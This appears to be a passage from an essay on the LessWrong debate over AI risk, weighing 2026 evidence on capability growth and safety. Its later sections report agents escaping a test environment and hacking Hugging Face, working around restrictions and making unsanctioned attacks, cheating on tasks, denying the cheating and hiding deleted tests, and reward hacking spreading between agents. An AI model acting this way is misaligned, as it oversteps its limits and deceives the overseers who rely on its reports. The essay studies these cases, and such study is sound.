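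LessWrong's defenders can fairly say that it didn't ignore these people. Turner published his accusations there, and its members had voted his essay on reward the fifth most valuable post of 2022. Belrose and Pope received long replies. Turner also had personal reasons for stepping back, including burnout. He left Google DeepMind in 2026 over a different matter, which he explained in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

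Having a separate website for optimists changes the debate even if the two sides still read each other. Optimists who talk mostly among themselves can polarize as easily as pessimists can. Those who remain on LessWrong also have fewer people around to object, which is how evaporative cooling makes a group more extreme.

### MIRI turns to the public

While the optimists were leaving, MIRI was also looking for a different audience. In January 2024 it announced that it had changed its strategy in 2023. ChatGPT had made it easier to discuss extinction with policymakers, and MIRI saw "a glimmer of hope" that governments would act. It listed policy first among its three objectives.

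In May 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) described MIRI's aim as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere. MIRI now ranked technical alignment research below policy, communications and research on how governments could enforce such a ban. A reader who welcomed the change wondered whether staff hired for their technical ability would be good at campaigning. By the end of the year, MIRI had enough money for about two more years (MIRI, 2024).

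MIRI's new strategy differed greatly from "Death with Dignity", which had advised people to stop expecting success. It also gave MIRI less reason to argue with Pope or Turner. Someone who thinks alignment is far beyond today's researchers gains little by debating which training method is most promising, and a campaign needs a message that outsiders can understand.

MIRI still brought its case to LessWrong. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Yudkowsky and Soares, summarized that case and concluded that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. The curators promoted the post, and by December 2026 it had 339 points and 221 comments. But a forecast displayed with it put its chance of reaching the top fifty in the review for 2025 at only 29%.

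### The book and its critics

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers about superintelligent AI. Several of its reviewers already knew the arguments well.

The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog took the danger seriously but put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at about 2.6%. He got there by multiplying five probabilities. He thought there was a 90% chance that people would build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training would fail to align them, and a 30% chance that better methods would fail too. He then allowed a 40% chance that people wouldn't shut the AI down after a warning, and an 80% chance that it would be able to defeat humanity:

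0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

Yudkowsky had objected to this method long before. In what he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", people who split an event into steps tend to forget that each probability should assume all the earlier steps have happened. For example, if ordinary training has already failed, alignment is probably harder than the reviewer expected, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the chance that they fail and the chance that nobody heeds the warning to 60% each gives a result of nearly 8%, which is three times the original figure but still far from the certainty in the book's title.

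Barnett reviewed the book with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. They argued that the book's case was unfalsifiable because it relied on stories and analogies and left room to dismiss any good behaviour by real systems. The reviewers had a commercial interest in rapid progress, but their complaint doesn't depend on it, and in 2022 Soares had conceded something similar about the sharp left turn. A defender can correctly answer that a claim about superintelligence may be true even if nobody can test it safely beforehand, but then people who doubt the claim can't be expected to accept it with much confidence.

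On LessWrong, defenders of the book replied to other reviewers within days. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, had argued that the book's case depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, and that the book barely defended this assumption. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the case doesn't depend on such a leap. His post had 235 points in August 2026, and a reply to MacAskill's critical review had 53. The disagreement between Collier and Harms resembled the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021, which four years of discussion hadn't settled.

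### Still talking in 2026

LessWrong continued to publish both sides. The reassessment of "AGI Ruin" that disputes how far training in safe conditions has to generalize appeared there in April 2026 and had 157 points by August. That month the site also published a post about Turner's departure from DeepMind and his disagreements with Yudkowsky, although Turner had largely stopped using LessWrong.

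Yudkowsky also debated in person. In August he spent 90 minutes on stage with Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute before becoming chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by looking for disagreements. They took turns stating a belief the other might reject, and the listener held a hand high or low to show how strongly he disagreed. Irving raised his hand when Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions, or anything much like them. They then spent much of their time on scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult to check unaided. The transcript appeared on LessWrong in November and soon afterwards had eight points and no comments.

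## Which side's claims have later AI systems supported?

By December 2026, newer AI systems had provided some evidence on several of the technical claims made from 2022 to 2024. The optimists' predictions about how developers would build powerful AI and how steadily it would improve have held up well. The evidence on safety methods is mixed, and Yudkowsky's main claim remains untested.

### Did the existing methods scale?

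In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope was "a lot more bullish" than Yudkowsky about the recipe behind ChatGPT. By Pope's account, Yudkowsky thought it too unreliable even to contribute much to the economy. Pope admitted that the models of the time had odd weaknesses. For example, GPT-4 beat most people in many difficult exams but couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence.

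In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Pope was right that language models could still improve a lot, and Yudkowsky's doubts look mistaken.

The recipe did change, however. Since 2024, companies have used far more reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody knows how far the 2023 recipe would have gone by itself. But developers didn't need the unfamiliar breakthrough that Yudkowsky expected, and Pope's list of existing ideas had included language models that learn to program better through self-driven practice.

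### Fast, but how smooth?

Pope also called progress "fast, but smooth", and Christiano had expected gradual change. The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

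The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Greenblatt (2025) gives earlier doubling times in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. A horizon that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year.

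| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 estimate | About 110 days | 10 times |

Greenblatt had seen good arguments for expecting much faster progress in 2025, but he found that even much larger training runs had produced no "very large jumps". That supports Pope and Christiano. But the growth rate has roughly tripled, so "smooth" can't mean that the old trend continued. *METR Time Horizons* had already put growth at about ten times a year in early 2026, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

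Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a clear acceleration around when the first reasoning models came out, though perhaps only in subjects like programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Kosoy had warned of a similar change of speed without a jump, but she had in mind AI designed to improve itself, which reasoning models are not. There are early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. A heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

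The measurements are also less precise than the doubling times suggest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that the longest horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 when Anthropic released a new model after only two and a half months. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the size of the increase is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

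Equal steps on METR's time-horizon scale can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. So ability could be improving unevenly even when METR's graph shows a straight line.

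Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objected that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If he is right, progress has been slower than it appears on the graph, which would make a sudden leap in practical ability even harder to find in the record.

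Pope made a related prediction, that AI wouldn't go suddenly from being better than people at some tasks to being "universally better at all tasks", and it has held up well so far. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Smooth progress may still leave little time. If it grew tenfold each year, a 27-hour horizon would reach a full working year of about 2,000 hours in just under two years. Christiano hoped that people would learn from weaker systems before stronger ones arrived, which depends on how fast people learn as well as how smoothly AI improves.

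### Have safety methods kept up?

Pope expected that new advances in ability would "not completely break the existing alignment techniques". If he was right, developers should be able to keep more capable models at least as well behaved as earlier ones.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

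OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Astra and Fable were the two strongest public models at the time, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, less than half the 18.6% of the smaller Gemini 4 Hydrogen. But Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The results support Pope's view that developers can train good behaviour into capable models, but they don't suggest that it comes automatically.

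A different test of a slightly earlier OpenAI model points the other way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release and watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made such attacks more often than two predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack tampers with something that other people's software relies on. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block this activity to see what the model would attempt without them, so the test doesn't show how often the released product would succeed.

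Agents have overreached outside simulations too. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, *Fortune* reported. That month Anthropic described unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use". Claude had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, though Anthropic called the impact minimal.

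In 2023 Pope argued that attacks on a chatbot's safeguards came from its users, because "ChatGPT isn't trying to jailbreak itself." That was a fair description of ChatGPT, but it doesn't fit agents that bypass restrictions without a hostile user, and on this point the evidence favours the pessimists. Like Soares in 2021, Bensinger and colleagues argued in 2025 that the persistence an AI needs to finish long tasks will make it resist people who get in its way. The agents in these incidents were apparently trying to finish their tasks, though, so their behaviour is weaker evidence that AI will develop ambitions of its own.

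### Deception before superintelligence

Item 13 of *AGI Ruin* concerns an AI that deliberately makes itself look more aligned than it is. Yudkowsky wrote that this problem "will appear at the superintelligent level", but he also guessed how early deception would appear "in earlier systems". Weaker systems have since deceived people, which he had allowed for, although the first quotation alone could be read as ruling it out.

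Some forms of deception are already common. AISI tested five leading models on hacking exercises, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of them wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. Milder cases occur in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests to a new format, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert.

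Mowshowitz doubted in 2022 that deception required superintelligence, and he was right. The findings also support Christiano's argument that researchers could study deception before it became lethal, since they now have plenty of examples. But hiding the deletion of one test is much simpler than pretending for months to share the developers' goals, and a fix for the first might not work on the second.

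Yudkowsky claimed more broadly in item 13 that many problems won't appear until AI is dangerous. Nobody can count the problems that haven't appeared, so this claim is as uncertain as it was in 2022. Bensinger and colleagues also warned that the first AIs to try deceiving their testers would be bad at it, and that some observers would wrongly conclude that deception was harmless. That is plausible, but a pessimist who treats clumsy deception as a warning and honest behaviour as possible concealment needs to explain what result would be reassuring.

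### Is it enough not to reward cheating?

Programming shows why Pope's advice, "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", is hard to follow. A computer can automatically reward a model whenever the model's code passes a set of tests. A model that passes without solving the problem still gets the reward and becomes more likely to cheat again.

This fits Pope's account of how bad habits form, and repairing the tests should remove one cause of cheating. But an Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This is more worrying than Pope's ice cream example, because one mistake in the rewards can affect behaviour well beyond the task where it occurred.

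Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and shared a record of their work. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated as well. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% cheated.

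The effect persisted when Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These experiments tested what agents do after seeing an example, not what training teaches them, so they don't refute Pope's advice. They show that refusing to accept a cheat is not enough once other agents have seen it. They also count against his suggestion that several models could keep one another honest. Vaid's agents needed only a bad example, not the elaborate bargains through which Yudkowsky had imagined AIs colluding. The AI reviewer still rejected the cheat, which suggests that models can help with checking if developers keep the checker separate from the workers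 and control what the workers see.

### The first critical try

As far as anyone can tell, no one has run an AI able to kill everyone, so Yudkowsky's "first critical try" has not happened yet. People survived every failure described above, and researchers could study what had gone wrong. Success with weaker systems is evidence about one that could kill everyone only to the extent that they are alike, and the pessimists and optimists have disagreed since 2021 about how alike they are.

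They can therefore accept the same facts about the Hugging Face breach and draw opposite lessons. Someone who agrees with Christiano would see it as an early failure that people could learn from while they could still recover. The public learned what agents could do, researchers investigated, and companies changed their practices. Anthropic, for example, suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after its own incidents. By November, OpenAI's newest models were cheating less than any others on Gray Swan's test.

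Pessimists emphasize how late people learned what AI systems could do. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post for the book's anniversary, pointed out that agents had started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. OpenAI did not begin to explain this publicly until the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was much worse than the company had first implied. If a more dangerous system escaped, a delay of two months could be fatal. The post also says that Anthropic "stumbled upon" a model with the hacking ability of a nation state, which suggests that developers don't always know what they are about to build.

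Good test results don't settle the argument either. Soares expected AI to keep improving on such tests before a sharp left turn, so a cheating rate of 0.8% wouldn't reassure him much. If Byrnes is right that the most powerful AI will work more like a brain than like a language model, the scores on Gray Swan's list, good or bad, are weak evidence about how that AI will behave.

Still, future models could provide a partial test. *AGI Ruin* warns that some problems "may recur after being suppressed by a first patch". Gray Swan runs its tests on each new release. If the methods that cut cheating to 0.8% keep working on models that can handle tasks ten times as long, and agents behave equally well in real use, that would be good evidence for Pope. Cheating that returns after each large gain in ability would be good evidence for Yudkowsky, even if every case is survivable.

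### Who has changed their mind?

The clearest changes are about speed. Cotra, who took part in the 2021 conversations and now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is rough.

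Christiano also seems to expect powerful AI sooner than he did. In 2022 he gave a 15% chance of runaway technological change by 2030. In November 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, he warned on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that superintelligent AI researchers, or even AIs capable of overthrowing governments, might arrive within a year. The later warning is clearly more urgent, though it gave no probability and concerned different events.

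Turner has become more hopeful about alignment but also more worried about reward-seeking AI. Yudkowsky's actions have changed more than his beliefs about the technical problem. He no longer tells readers to prepare for a dignified death, and the anniversary post opens by celebrating "still being alive and fighting". But he was still pessimistic about aligning superintelligence in his August 2026 debate with Irving.

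Mowshowitz, who had accepted most of Yudkowsky's list in 2022, sounded a little more hopeful at Thanksgiving in 2026, when he wrote that he was increasingly thankful that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". A week earlier he had written that AI's capabilities were "advancing scary fast".
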